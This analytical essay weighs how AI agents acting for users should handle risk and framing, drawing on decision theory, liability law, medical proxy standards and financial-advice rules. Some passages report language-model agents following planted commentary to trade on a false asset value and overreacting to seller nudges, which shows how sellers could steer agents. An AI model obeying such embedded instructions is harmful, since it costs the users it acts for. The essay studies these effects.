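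Clatterbuck et al. and Thoma both write that Buchak does not justify making caution the default, but her 2017 article does offer a reason. When a choice turns out badly, the recipient can ask why the decider did not choose differently, and Buchak thinks that worse outcomes need a stronger justification. If your heat pack leaves someone in intense pain, "It might have been a spasm" is a poor answer. "It might have been a pulled muscle" is a better answer if you chose ice and it failed to relieve their moderate pain. A missed benefit still needs some justification, so a large enough possible benefit can justify taking a risk.

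A critic could reply that this argument assumes what it needs to prove. Intense pain already counts as much worse than moderate pain, and a risk-neutral person would see no reason to give it extra weight.

Buchak's default also requires caution with losses. With r(p) = p², an even chance of winning €12 is worth €3, and an even chance of losing €12 is as bad as a sure loss of €9. An agent with this attitude would pay almost €9 of its user's money to avoid the losing gamble, while the typical person in the 1992 prospect theory formulas would pay less than €5. Buchak's theory is about how people may rationally choose, not how they usually do, but many users would probably find such an agent too careful with losses.

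She also says that people already seem to follow the cautious rule. The meta-analysis by Batteux and colleagues supports this for medical choices, like the one in her example, but not for financial gains.

Thoma's survey describes several other positions. Bovens thinks deciders are allowed to be more cautious than the recipient would be, because they feel responsible if things go badly. Thoma objects that if deciders may use their own attitude to risk, it is unclear why they may do so only to be more careful. Hecht argues that deciders may take a bold gamble for someone in need if it could lift that person to a minimally decent life. Jonker thinks people's vulnerability is a particularly strong reason for caution when their attitude to risk is unknown.

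Buchak uses her default to argue that society should give extra weight to people who are worse off, and many of her critics object to this further step. Nebel argues in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* that her method can recommend choices that go against everyone's rational preferences. Mogensen objects to extending the cautious default to choices for future generations. These objections do not show that you should use the heat pack, but they are relevant to developers who set one default for many users. There is also an argument for risk neutrality in that situation.

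### What developers owe their users

Developers also have legal and moral reasons to control how much risk an agent takes. Clatterbuck and colleagues start from *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the case behind modern negligence law, and its duty to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm. A developer who never checks how an agent handles risk is negligent, and one who knowingly releases an agent that takes unreasonable risks is reckless.

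They therefore recommend extensive testing and public track records. For a travel agent program, these might include the share of flights users missed and the average time they spent in airports. Such records are easier to provide for tools than for proxies, because every proxy agent behaves differently.

Developers have options between a pure proxy and a single fixed risk level. They could let an agent copy its user's risk attitude within limits, start with a default that the user can partly adjust, or offer a menu of agents with different fixed risk levels. Users who make an informed choice from a menu take on some responsibility. Even so, it might be irresponsible to offer an investment agent that puts everything into lottery tickets.

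Asking users to approve each decision does not always give them real control. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. The car alerted its test driver 0.2 seconds before impact, but prosecutors charged only her. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that developers of AI agents may be tempted to avoid liability in a similar way, by asking for the user's approval at the last second.

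Courts had not settled who is liable for such systems when Clatterbuck and colleagues wrote in 2024. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a refund that its chatbot had wrongly promised, while a car dealership did not have to honour its chatbot's offer of a new car for $1.

Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that users can lose out by missing gains as well as by taking losses. If the two Schwab portfolios kept earning the same average returns, $10,000 would grow in 30 years to about $103,000 in the conservative one and $174,000 in the aggressive one. A user who would have accepted the larger swings could fairly complain about the missing $71,000, while a user who needed the money just after a 44% fall could complain about the aggressive portfolio. Giving the second complaint much more weight than the first is itself a form of risk aversion, so the duty of care does not settle whether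 the default should be cautious. But people are more likely to get compensation for losses than for missed gains, which gives developers a legal reason to choose caution even when it doesn't serve the user.

Overall, Clatterbuck and colleagues favour tools, partly because they doubt that developers can measure individual attitudes to risk accurately enough for proxy agents. Ellis and Huang's results weaken that reason, but they do not affect the other main reason, which is that a proxy agent would copy reckless users too, and other people may bear the consequences. Copying users who are not reckless can also be dangerous. For example, a self-driving car that copied its passenger's dread of being late might drive 30 miles per hour over the speed limit.

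## An argument for risk neutrality when one design decides for many users

A company that releases an AI agent decides in advance how the agent will make thousands of risky choices. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that this affects how much caution is reasonable. Someone who makes the same choice for everybody may have good reason not to play safe, even if a person who faces that choice only once has good reason to.

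### One choice or all of them

Thoma's argument runs as follows.

- Artificial agents such as self-driving cars and trading programs cannot yet bear moral responsibility themselves, so they act on behalf of humans.
- An agent could stand in for its user, or for someone who controls many agents at once, such as a designer or a regulator.
- A person who faces a risky choice once may reasonably be cautious. An agent that stands in for this person should therefore be able to be cautious too.
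- A designer decides many such choices together. If they are independent, always taking the option with the higher expected value almost certainly gives a better total.
- It would be unreasonable to give up an almost certain improvement, so an agent that stands in for the designer should be risk neutral.

The moral proxy problem is Thoma's name for the question of whom the agent stands in for. This question differs slightly from the choice between proxy agents and off-the-shelf tools, because a designer can take the users' standpoint without giving them any control, by building in a best guess at what they would want. Thoma argues that designers who make agents maximise expected value, as is standard, have already taken the designer's standpoint, often without noticing. She does not conclude that every agent should be risk neutral.

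In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre has a single team and two accidents. The team can save one person for certain at the first accident, or go to the second, where it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks many people would choose the first, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. But if a designer has to settle 100 such choices at once, always choosing the first option saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average.

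In another example, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A cautious driver might stay in lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 such choices, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. The chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250 is 0.7%.

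### The same bet 100 times

Compared with the safe rescue, the risky one saves either two more people or one fewer. If we replace each life with €100, the risky rescue becomes a bet with an even chance of winning €200 or losing €100, much like one that the economist Paul Samuelson made famous. The bet gains €50 on average, yet many people would refuse it, as the 1992 prospect theory formulas predict.

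Over 100 independent bets, the expected total is €5,000. The total is negative only if 33 or fewer bets win, which has a probability of about 0.04%. The same calculation applies to the 100 rescues, so the safe policy's chance of saving more people is also about 0.04%, well within Thoma's estimate of less than 0.5%.

The number of choices needed depends on how much better the risky option is on average. Thoma also considers a rescue with only a 34% chance of saving three people, which saves 1.02 on average. Over 100 rescues, that policy has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the safe one. Reducing that chance to below 1% would take around 27,000 rescues. A designer can therefore assume that the risky policy is almost certainly better if its advantage is large or there are very many choices, but having more than one user is not enough.

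### When the bets are not independent

If all 100 bets depend on the same movement in the stock market, they amount to one large bet, with an even chance of winning €20,000 or losing €10,000. Weaker links between bets matter too. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a standard formula to show why adding more agents does not remove a risk that they share:

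variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here N is the number of agents, σ is the standard deviation for one agent, and ρ is the average correlation between pairs of agents. The first part shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. For the €200 bet, σ is €150, which gives the following results for 100 bets.

| Correlation between bets | Standard deviation of the average result | Chance of an overall loss |
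|---|---|---|
| 0 | €15 | 0.04% |
| 0.01 | €21 | about 1% |
| 0.1 | €50 | about 16% |
| 1 | €150 | 50% |

(The two middle percentages assume that the totals roughly follow a bell curve.)

With a correlation of 0.1, even a million bets would leave about a 15% chance of an overall loss. The expected result is still €50 per bet, so a designer who is already risk neutral would accept. But Thoma's case for risk neutrality depends on the near certainty of a better total. Without that near certainty, a designer may have the same reason for caution as a person who faces the bet once.

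Agents can also fail together by making the same mistake. Suppose they all estimate the chance of winning at 50% when it is really 30%. The 100 bets then lose €1,000 on average, and placing more of them makes an overall loss more likely.

Ross and colleagues found signs that language models make correlated errors. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and set aside the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The rest was correlated enough across models that averaging over any number of them would remove only about half of the variance. More capable models were more alike, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. The evidence for the trend with capability is limited, because all 21 pairs came from the same seven models. If that trend holds, users would gain little protection from spreading their money across agents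 from different companies.

The researchers then simulated a market in which language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as the share of models grew. When every model read commentary claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high, prices followed the true value less closely as the share grew. Pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline once models had replaced all the random traders. The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower value, so part of the failure came from following instructions rather than from poor judgment, though the difference would hardly matter to users who lost money.

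A designer could respond by treating separate risks differently from shared ones. An agent that books restaurants could be risk neutral about whether a table is free, since one user's bad luck is mostly unrelated to another's. An agent that invests savings would need to be more cautious about a market crash, even from the designer's standpoint.

### Who gets the total?

When 100 users each take the bet once, about half of them lose €100. The total is almost certain to be positive, so spreading the bet across many users reduces the designer's risk. But this doesn't help the users who lose, and each user still faces an even chance of a loss that they would have refused.

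The problem is less serious in Thoma's own examples. Suppose the first accident has one victim and the second has three. Someone who knows only that they will be one of the four has a 25% chance of survival under the safe policy and a 37.5% chance under the risky one. They will either live or die, so the risky policy is better for them however cautious they are. Caution about the number of people saved is therefore not caution on behalf of any particular victim. With money, a cautious user does prefer keeping what they have to taking the bet, so the case for risk neutrality is weaker when an agent gambles with its user's savings.

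A company could deal with this by pooling the results. If the 100 users shared the total equally, each would gain about €50 on average and have a 0.04% chance of losing anything, so even cautious users would probably agree. But the company would then be running something like an investment fund, and pooling would not work for a missed flight or a failed operation.

Without pooling, respecting each user's caution can mean giving up a certain gain for the group. Suppose one coin toss decides two users' bets, so that one wins €200 whenever the other loses €100. Together they always gain €100, but each would refuse their own bet. A designer must either override what both users want or turn down the certain gain. Social choice theorists have proved more general conflicts of this kind, as *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* explains.

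The same survey reports a compromise by Scharding, who thinks honouring everyone's attitude to risk would be unworkable. Scharding instead considers a public risk justified if a person with the population's average attitude would accept it. If that person would refuse the €200 bet, this rule rejects it for everyone, including users who wanted to take it. Current models may already be close to the average attitude. Sun and colleagues suggest that training on feedback from many people pulls models towards a consensus about risk, though they did not test this explanation.

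### One user with many bets

The case is different when one user faces the bet 100 times, because the later gains go to the person who bore the earlier losses. Thoma accepts in a footnote that users who face a kind of risk very often may have reason to be risk neutral about it. Her examples are choices that are rare and serious for the individual, where the two standpoints lead to different decisions.

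An agent that handles hundreds of small purchases a year could therefore be close to risk neutral about each one, even for a cautious user. This reasoning does not extend to the same user's pension, since they retire only once. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect automation to give people many more chances to make key decisions, which would make caution about each one less sensible. They also worry that cautious people who do not adapt would be left behind.

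Whether caution fades with repetition depends on the formula that represents it. In Buchak's formula with r(p) = p², one bet is worth −€25, so the user refuses it, but all 100 bets together are worth about €4,150, so the same user accepts them. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, similarly argues that Buchak's theory gives nearly the same advice as expected utility theory when people judge whole courses of action instead of single choices. Wilkinson (2021), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, replies that such long-run arguments do not defeat theories that allow risk aversion.

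Under another common formula, repeating a bet never reduces caution. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) includes training statements for a model that is risk neutral by default but lets a developer or operator set its attitude to risk. If they specify a number α, the model values an amount of money x as −exp(−αx). With α = 0.005 per euro, it would pay about €1.65 to avoid the €200 bet, which seems like ordinary caution. But it would also pay about €165 to avoid 100 independent bets, despite their expected gain of €5,000 and tiny chance of an overall loss. A developer who offers such a setting should therefore check its effect over a long series of choices.

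Even a user who will face many bets may not be able to afford early losses. Someone with €300 who keeps taking the €200 bet has about a 24% chance of running out of money at some point. An agent that is risk neutral about small sums still needs to account for how much its user can afford to lose.

### Reasons for each standpoint

Thoma gives two main arguments for the user's standpoint. One concerns responsibility gaps, which arise when an agent causes harm and nobody seems responsible. If holding users responsible were the only way to close such a gap, it would be unfair to make them answer for choices that only make sense across thousands of cases. German law, for instance, makes individual users liable for damage caused by parking sensors. But the argument fails if designers can be held responsible instead, as many writers think they can.

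Thoma finds the other argument more promising. Reasonable people disagree about risk, and liberal neutrality is the idea that governments and powerful companies should not impose one side of such a disagreement on everyone. They could respect neutrality by letting each user choose a risk setting. In the seminar talk *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, Thoma notes that supporters of adjustable ethical settings usually forget to include risk. She also objects that when they call it paternalistic for a company to decide, they assume the decision belonged to the user.

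Liberal neutrality seems to support a user's authority over their own savings more strongly than over other people's safety. In the lane example, the driver's passenger is safe either way, and the people at risk have not agreed to the driver's attitude to risk. Thoma replies that if several such attitudes are morally acceptable, imposing one on the driver still needs a justification.

A reader commenting on Thoma's summary for the London School of Economics raises a further difficulty. If a person could reasonably attend either accident, a designer can't tell from the user's standpoint which choice to program. The chapter's options are to let users set the level of risk, copy typical judgments, or follow Buchak and use the most cautious reasonable attitude. These could produce quite different agents, so the designer still has to choose among them.

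In favour of the designer's standpoint, Thoma points out that designers make all the choices at once, so they would have to ignore what they know about the total to copy users' caution. Another argument is about luck. Two people may use identical cars in identical ways, but only one of them meets a pedestrian who stumbles into the road. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that blaming only the unlucky user would be unfair, and they would hold all users responsible together. Thoma adds that holding the company responsible would also avoid the unfairness.

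Coordination is a weaker reason than it first appears. If everyone sets their car to protect its own passengers first, everyone may end up less safe than if all the cars gave more weight to other people's safety. Common rules could also prevent traffic jams. But users can see these benefits and agree to a shared rule, so the two standpoints lead to the same design. In the rescue and lane examples, one agent's choice does not affect another's outcome, so a cautious user gains nothing by agreeing to a risk-neutral rule.

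Deciding from the designer's standpoint also moves power from many people to a few. Drivers and rescue coordinators used to make these decisions separately, and no company or government could control their choices in such detail. Thoma considers this a serious drawback and thinks the right answer may depend on the context.

### Can users and companies share responsibility?

Many writers hold that users and designers share responsibility for what an artificial agent does. Clatterbuck and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Sven Nyholm, divide that responsibility partly by who supervises the agent. They compare two car crashes from 2016. In the Tesla crash, the company expected the person in the car to watch the road and take over if necessary, so it could make sense to hold that person accountable. In the Google crash, the company's engineers monitored the car and updated its software,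 so Google was at least partly responsible.

Thoma's argument makes such sharing harder to justify. If cars copy their users' caution and more people die overall, it seems unfair to blame the designers, who would have avoided the higher death toll. If cars are risk neutral, some users will have to live with a death that a more cautious car would have prevented, and it seems unfair to blame them for a decision they would not have made. Negotiation does not solve this, because designers and users would first have to agree whether they are negotiating about one choice or all of them.

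Supervision can help decide who should be responsible for a crash, but it doesn't settle how cautious the car should have been. A menu of risk levels goes further, since a user who picks the cautious car knowingly accepts some of the consequences. Thoma anticipates this reply and doubts that it is enough, because users may know how an agent will behave when they choose to use it and still reasonably refuse to take responsibility for features that make sense only as a policy for the whole public.

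## A user whose choice turns on the wording: copy, correct or ask

Suppose a user cancels an order for a kitchen, and the seller claims the €6,000 the user had set aside for it. The seller offers to settle for €4,000, which would leave the user with €2,000. If the user refuses, an arbitrator will decide, and the user has a one-third chance of keeping all €6,000 and a two-thirds chance of keeping nothing. The offer expires tonight, and the user's AI agent has to accept or refuse it.

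The agent knows from similar disputes that this user settles when an offer is described as keeping €2,000, but goes to arbitration when it is described as losing €4,000. The outcomes are the same, so this is a framing effect, and the prospect theory formulas from 1992 predict it. In the gain frame, arbitration is worth as much to the typical person as keeping €1,740 for certain, which is less than the €2,000 offer. In the loss frame, it is as bad as a sure loss of €3,130, which means keeping €2,870, more than the offer.

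### What should the agent copy?

The agent could copy the user's attitude to risk, their sensitivity to wording, or the extra shift a person might make when choosing for someone else.

The agent has good reason to copy the user's attitude to risk. The user will have to live with the result, and expected value doesn't favour either option, because arbitration leaves them with €2,000 on average, the same as settling. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that people dislike risk for different reasons. Some mainly want to avoid the worst outcome, which here means losing all €6,000. Others dislike not knowing the odds, and they have a further reason to settle if the one-third chance is only the agent's guess.

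Thoma's doubt still applies, since a user who is cautious only to protect their money may not need a cautious agent. In practice, the agent also can't tell which attitude to copy until it has decided what to do about the wording, because this user is risk averse in the gain frame and risk seeking in the loss frame.

Copying the user's sensitivity to wording also has defenders. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) draws on the economist Michael Bacharach's argument that people can respond to how a choice is presented without contradicting themselves. The user may see "the €2,000 I keep" and "the €4,000 I lose" as different things, even if an outside observer treats them as one. The paper adds that people who know their choices depend on context might still want those who act for them to respect those choices.

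This argument is weaker when only the agent reads the offer. A user who reads that they will lose €4,000 may feel worse about settling, and that feeling could be a reason to refuse. If the agent reads it instead, the user may learn only the next morning that they have €2,000 left. And since the seller wrote the offer, its wording is not evidence of what the user wants.

### How a seller could steer the agent

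An agent that copies the user's sensitivity to wording gives a lot of power to whoever writes the offer. Under the 1992 formulas, if the seller described the settlement as money kept, the agent would accept an offer that left the user with only €1,750, which is €250 less than the user would keep on average by going to arbitration. If a law firm that earns fees from arbitration described the settlement as money lost, the agent would refuse even an offer that left the user with €2,800. That refusal would cost the user €800 on average, plus the firm's fees.

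Someone who controls the wording of two offers in a row could take money from the user for nothing. For example, a firm that trades in disputes could take over the user's case and let them keep €1,800 for certain. It could then describe this as losing €4,200 and offer to return the case for the €1,800 plus another €500. A user who followed the formulas would accept both deals and end up with the same case and €500 less. A person would probably notice, but an agent that judged each offer separately might make the same trades repeatedly.

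A developer could prevent this trick without making the agent's preferences consistent. Infante and colleagues note that someone who never trades what they have is safe from it, however odd their other choices are. But a rule against repeated trades would not protect the user from one badly worded settlement.

The agent may also react to wording itself, regardless of what it has learned from the user. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between pairs of products in an online shop, and added messages such as "This product is a best seller!" to some pages. These messages changed people's chance of choosing a product by about 10 percentage points. The models' responses to messages, prices, ratings and product order were often three to ten times as large as people's. Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading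 nudges than humans*, reports a similar finding from a later study.

The shopping experiment did not strictly test gain and loss wording, because its negative messages, such as a notice that the buyer could not return the product, added new facts instead of restating old ones. The results are still a warning, because sellers can easily test which messages work on an agent and then use them on every customer who shops through one.

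### The extra shift that human deciders may make

If the user asked a friend to handle the dispute, the friend might choose differently, even with the same wording. An agent could imitate this self–other difference too. The table shows how far the user's figures would then move. The amplification row assumes that γ, which controls how much people distort probabilities, falls by 0.06, and the attenuation row assumes that both figures move halfway to €2,000. The sizes of these changes are arbitrary.

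| What the agent copies | Value of arbitration, gain frame | Value of arbitration, loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own choices | €1,740 | €2,870 |
| The same, with amplification | €1,630 | €3,100 |
| The same, with attenuation | €1,870 | €2,440 |

The €2,000 offer lies between the two figures in every row, so the agent would still settle in the gain frame and go to arbitration in the loss frame. The shift would change the agent's choice only for some other offers. For example, an agent that copied the user would refuse €2,600 in the loss frame, but one that also copied attenuation would accept it.

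The main argument for copying the shift is that recipients might want it. The Munich recipients seemed to welcome extra caution with likely gains, but showed little sign of wanting extra boldness with losses. A user may also expect other people to be careful with their money.

A developer would find it hard to know which shift to copy because the experiments disagree about its direction. People may choose differently for others because they fear blame, feel the recipient's losses less keenly or have their own money at stake, but none of these reasons makes the choice better for the user. An agent could still learn the shift by accident if its developer trained it on records of advisers choosing for clients.

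### Four policies for the same dispute

The agent could follow one of four policies. It could copy the user's choices, including the effects of wording; restate the offer in final amounts and apply the user's attitude to risk; maximise expected value; or show the user both wordings and ask. The table compares these policies for three settlements, assuming that arbitration is worth €1,720 to the user once the wording no longer matters.

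| Policy | Settlement leaves €1,800 | Settlement leaves €2,000 | Settlement leaves €2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, gain frame | settle | settle | settle |
| Copy, loss frame | arbitrate | arbitrate | arbitrate |
| Final amounts and the user's risk attitude | settle | settle | settle |
| Maximise expected value | arbitrate | either | settle |
| Show both wordings and ask | user decides | user decides | user decides |

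Only an agent that copies the user changes its choice with the wording. In the loss frame, it turns down a guaranteed €2,500 for a gamble worth €2,000 on average.

The agent that restates the offer also gives up €200 on average when it accepts €1,800, but in return the user avoids a two-thirds chance of losing everything, which matters to them in this example. An agent that maximises expected value would take that chance. This user has only one dispute, so they could lose everything even though, as the agent's designer might point out, thousands of users with separate disputes would almost certainly keep more in total.

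The agent also can't use expected value to decide on the original offer, because both options leave the user with €2,000 on average. A small practical difference would break the tie, such as a €50 arbitration fee, in which case the agent should settle. If there is no such difference, the developer needs a fixed rule for ties, because otherwise the agent may still choose based on the wording.

Asking takes the user's time, so the agent should weigh that time against the loss from a wrong guess. Suppose the user, after thinking about both wordings, would value arbitration at either €1,720 or €2,220, and the agent considers these equally likely. If it settles without asking, it has a 50% chance of making a mistake that costs the user the equivalent of €220, so asking is worth up to about €110. In a dispute over €60, asking would be worth about €1, which hardly justifies an interruption.

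### Can the agent correct the user's choices?

The figures of €1,720 and €2,220 come from a method of correcting people's answers. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) assume that expected utility theory is right about how people should choose, and that prospect theory better describes how they do choose. Infante and colleagues explain the method with a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky treatments but gave conflicting answers.

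The doctor would proceed as follows.

- Fit prospect theory to the patient's answers, to estimate how the patient values outcomes, how they distort probabilities and how loss averse they are.
- Replace the distorted probabilities with the true ones, and set the loss-aversion factor to 1.
- Keep the estimated values of the outcomes, and choose the treatment with the highest expected value on that scale.

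In the kitchen dispute, using true probabilities makes little difference in the gain frame. The formulas weight a one-third chance of a gain at 0.336, close to the true probability, so the value of arbitration falls only from €1,740 to €1,720. In the loss frame, they weight a two-thirds chance of a loss at only 0.56, so correcting the weight lowers the value of arbitration from €2,870 to €2,220. The loss-aversion factor again cancels out.

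The gap between the frames shrinks from more than €1,100 to about €500, but the user still settles in one frame and refuses in the other. The remaining gap arises because the value function is curved and starts from a different point in each frame. The agent settles if it measures from €0 and goes to arbitration if it measures from €6,000. Expected utility theory requires a single scale for final amounts, so the developer has to pick a starting point, and that choice determines whether the agent settles. The table of policies used €0.

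### Is there a true preference to find?

Such corrections can reveal what the user really wants only if the user has a consistent preference that wording and other influences distort. Infante and colleagues describe this kind of user as an inner rational agent inside a psychological shell, and they argue that neither psychology nor economics gives us a reason to believe that such an agent exists.

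They ask where the error is supposed to be. A user who gives a one-third chance the wrong weight still knows that the chance is one in three, and would say so if asked, even though they behave as if they had a false belief about the odds. The formula describes the user's choices reasonably well, but this doesn't mean that the user tried to calculate an expected value and got it wrong.

A well-known experiment with coffee mugs shows a similar difficulty. Students who already had a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Such a large difference is hard to defend, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Similarly, someone can think it foolish to let the word "lose" decide a €6,000 dispute and still not know whether the user should settle.

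Infante and colleagues also imagine someone with perfect attention, information, memory and self-control choosing between cake and fruit in a cafeteria. This person still feels drawn to whichever is at the front of the counter. If good reasoning ranks neither above the other, following that feeling is not a mistake. So even a perfect reasoner's choices could depend on presentation, and removing the user's errors might not remove the framing effect.

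In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) defends correction without assuming that people have an inner rational agent whose preferences are already consistent. Beck distinguishes procedural rationality, which roughly concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns how well their attitudes fit together. A correction could then aim to make the user's preferences consistent. But this does not solve the agent's problem, because the user would be consistent whether they always settled or always went to arbitration.

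Researchers also disagree about how to tell which choices are mistakes. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three tests in experiments on risky choice: looking for specific misunderstandings, asking people how confident they are, and checking whether people show the same pattern in a related task where it is clearly wrong. The tests identified different choices as mistakes and had conflicting implications for which attitudes to risk are legitimate. A developer could therefore justify different corrections by picking a different test.

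Some mistakes are clear. Infante and colleagues accept that people who choose a more expensive tariff for exactly the same energy have probably made one. An agent could safely correct a user who was about to accept €1,900 because they had overlooked an offer of €2,000 on the same terms. The agent wouldn't need a theory about the user's attitude to risk.

Infante and colleagues also accept a more modest use of the correction method. A doctor who needs a workable model could adjust a patient's answers to make them consistent, as long as nobody claims that the result is what the patient secretly wanted. They call this regularisation. Bleichrodt and colleagues sometimes defend their method similarly, as the best available option when someone has to decide from poor data.

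This seems the right way to understand an agent that restates the dispute in final amounts. Restating is a convention that protects the user from the seller's wording, and the developer should describe it to users that way. Li, Li and Wakker (2014) argue in *If nudge cannot be applied* that paternalism is sometimes unavoidable. Tonight's offer is an example if the agent can't reach the user, because either decision overrides the choice the user would have made under one of the wordings.

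### Showing the user both wordings

Bleichrodt and colleagues prefer interviewing the client to correcting the answers afterwards. In an interview, the client can see which choices conflict and reconsider them. An agent that can reach its user could also let the user reconsider, by giving both the amount kept and the amount lost under each option: "You can keep €2,000 and lose €4,000 for certain. Or you can take a one-third chance of keeping all €6,000 and a two-thirds chance of losing it all."

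Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tested this kind of procedure on 596 Cornell students who made hypothetical choices about retirement investments. They showed the students which of their choices conflicted with the rules of expected utility and let them change their minds. On average, the reconsidered choices followed all but one of the rules more closely. The exception concerned a counterfactual reference point, a starting position that the students had to imagine.

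That exception matters here because the kitchen dispute also depends on a reference point. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents, too, often wanted to be cautious in one version of a problem and bold in the other, even after seeing both. Some users may therefore reply that they would settle when thinking about what they keep but refuse when thinking about what they lose. That reply would show that the user has no fixed preference, which at least gives the agent a better reason to use a default.

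The way the agent asks could also influence the answer. DeKay found framing effects in people even when every option was fully described, so it may matter whether the agent mentions the €2,000 or the €4,000 first. Infante and colleagues make a related point about the statistician Leonard Savage, who broke the rules of his own theory when he first answered a pair of lottery questions. Savage redescribed the lotteries, found that he preferred the safer one and changed one of his earlier answers to make his choices consistent. A different description might have led him to change the other answer instead.

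People seem to want a say in what agents do for them. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey of 289 US adults about 45 everyday and work tasks. In their comments, respondents tended to prefer agents that could do much of the work while a person kept oversight, approval or the final decision. Those who expected to save money were more willing to let an agent handle a task. Respondents gave their preferences in advance, and they might feel differently after an agent had interrupted them repeatedly.

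### What doctors and relatives do

Medicine has two standards for choosing on behalf of a patient who can't decide. The decider either tries to choose as the patient would have chosen, which is called substituted judgement, or chooses what is best for the patient, which is called the best-interests standard. Many US states start with substituted judgement and turn to best interests when nobody knows what the patient would have wanted. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 uses best interests but requires the decider to consider the patient's past and present wishes and feelings.

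A proxy agent follows something like substituted judgement, which asks what the user would have chosen. This works poorly for a user whose choice depends on the wording, because the question has two answers. Under the best-interests standard, the agent considers the user's circumstances instead. If the user needs €1,500 for rent next week, settling secures it, while arbitration has a two-thirds chance of leaving them unable to pay. If they have plenty of savings and don't need the money until next year, this reason for caution doesn't apply. Either way, the agent can reach an answer without considering how the seller phrased the offer.

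The best-interests standard gives the decider more room to impose their own values. Substituted judgement leaves less room for that, but people are often wrong about what their relatives want. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that human proxies misstate patients' wishes in about a third of cases.

Sim and colleagues asked whether an AI agent could do better. They had 15 people aged 40 or over train an agent to decide whether doctors should try to restart their heart in five imagined situations. The participants agreed with 86.7% of the agent's decisions. This is encouraging, but it isn't a fair comparison with relatives. The group was small, the agent had just learned the participants' preferences, and people may agree with a decision they are shown even if they would have chosen differently themselves. The study also did not test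 whether describing outcomes in terms of survival rather than death changed the decisions.

Participants disagreed about how much authority such an agent should have. Some wanted it only to help them think about their wishes, while others could imagine it acting as their proxy, with a person approving each decision.

### What the law asks of financial advisers

If the €6,000 were an investment, rules for financial advisers might apply. The main EU law is MiFID II, a 2014 directive. It requires a firm that gives investment advice or manages a client's portfolio to ask about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and goals, and to recommend something suitable. The firm must consider both the client's risk tolerance and their ability to bear losses, which can differ because a person may enjoy risk but be unable to afford it.

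The more detailed EU rules require firms to take reasonable steps to ensure that the information they collect is reliable, including checking it for consistency. An adviser whose client accepted a risk under one description and refused it under another would therefore have good reason to ask again before acting. The rules do not specify which answer the adviser should follow if the client stands by both.

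In the United States, the duty depends on the type of professional. Since 2020, brokers have had to follow Regulation Best Interest when they recommend an investment to an ordinary customer. They must have a reasonable basis for believing the recommendation is in the customer's best interest, given a profile that includes risk tolerance. They also may not put their own interests first. Registered investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty.

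Both systems are closest to the policy of restating the offer and applying the client's risk attitude, but they also check what the client can afford. Neither requires advisers simply to maximise expected value. An agent that copied the effects of wording on a client's choices would be hard to defend under either system, especially if its company also earned money from the product it chose. A general assistant that settles a dispute about a kitchen probably falls outside these rules, but a developer could still use them as a model.

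Some evidence suggests that automated advice based on personal characteristics can help. Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, ran a ten-week investment experiment. Some investors received automated advice, some had a program carry out its recommendations by default, and others invested on their own. The advice did not make people more likely to start investing, but it made them more likely to continue and helped them avoid mistakes. So an adviser can take account of a client's attitude to risk without copying everything the client would do.

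### How much risk do people ask an AI agent to take?

Many of these problems would be smaller if users told their agents how much risk to take. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare how much risk people ask an AI agent to take for them with how much they take themselves. It is therefore unknown whether people want an agent to be more careful than they are, or whether their instructions change when a choice involves losses.

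The closest experiment is probably Ellis and Huang's test of written instructions. The agent matched 65% of a person's lottery choices with no information about them, and instructions raised that by only six percentage points. People often used words such as "highest" and "chance" in their instructions, while instructions that an AI wrote from the same people's choices were more likely to mention expected value. Someone who asks for "the highest chance of winning" has not said how much money they would give up for it.

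Other experiments suggest that the way people give instructions could change how much risk they ask for. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied tasks in which people could earn more by cheating. People asked for more cheating when they could set a general goal or supply examples than when they had to tell the machine exactly what to do. Something similar might happen with risk-taking, even though it isn't dishonest. A user might hesitate to write "gamble my €6,000" but be happy to tell the agent to "get as much back as possible".

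*Humans' Use of AI Assistance* reports that a change in how a task is framed can make people less reluctant to hand it to an AI. Users also need to know what the AI will do with the task. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) shows in a theoretical model that people who misjudge how well an AI's choices match their own preferences can end up worse off than without one. A user who assumes that their agent ignores the seller's wording could make this mistake.

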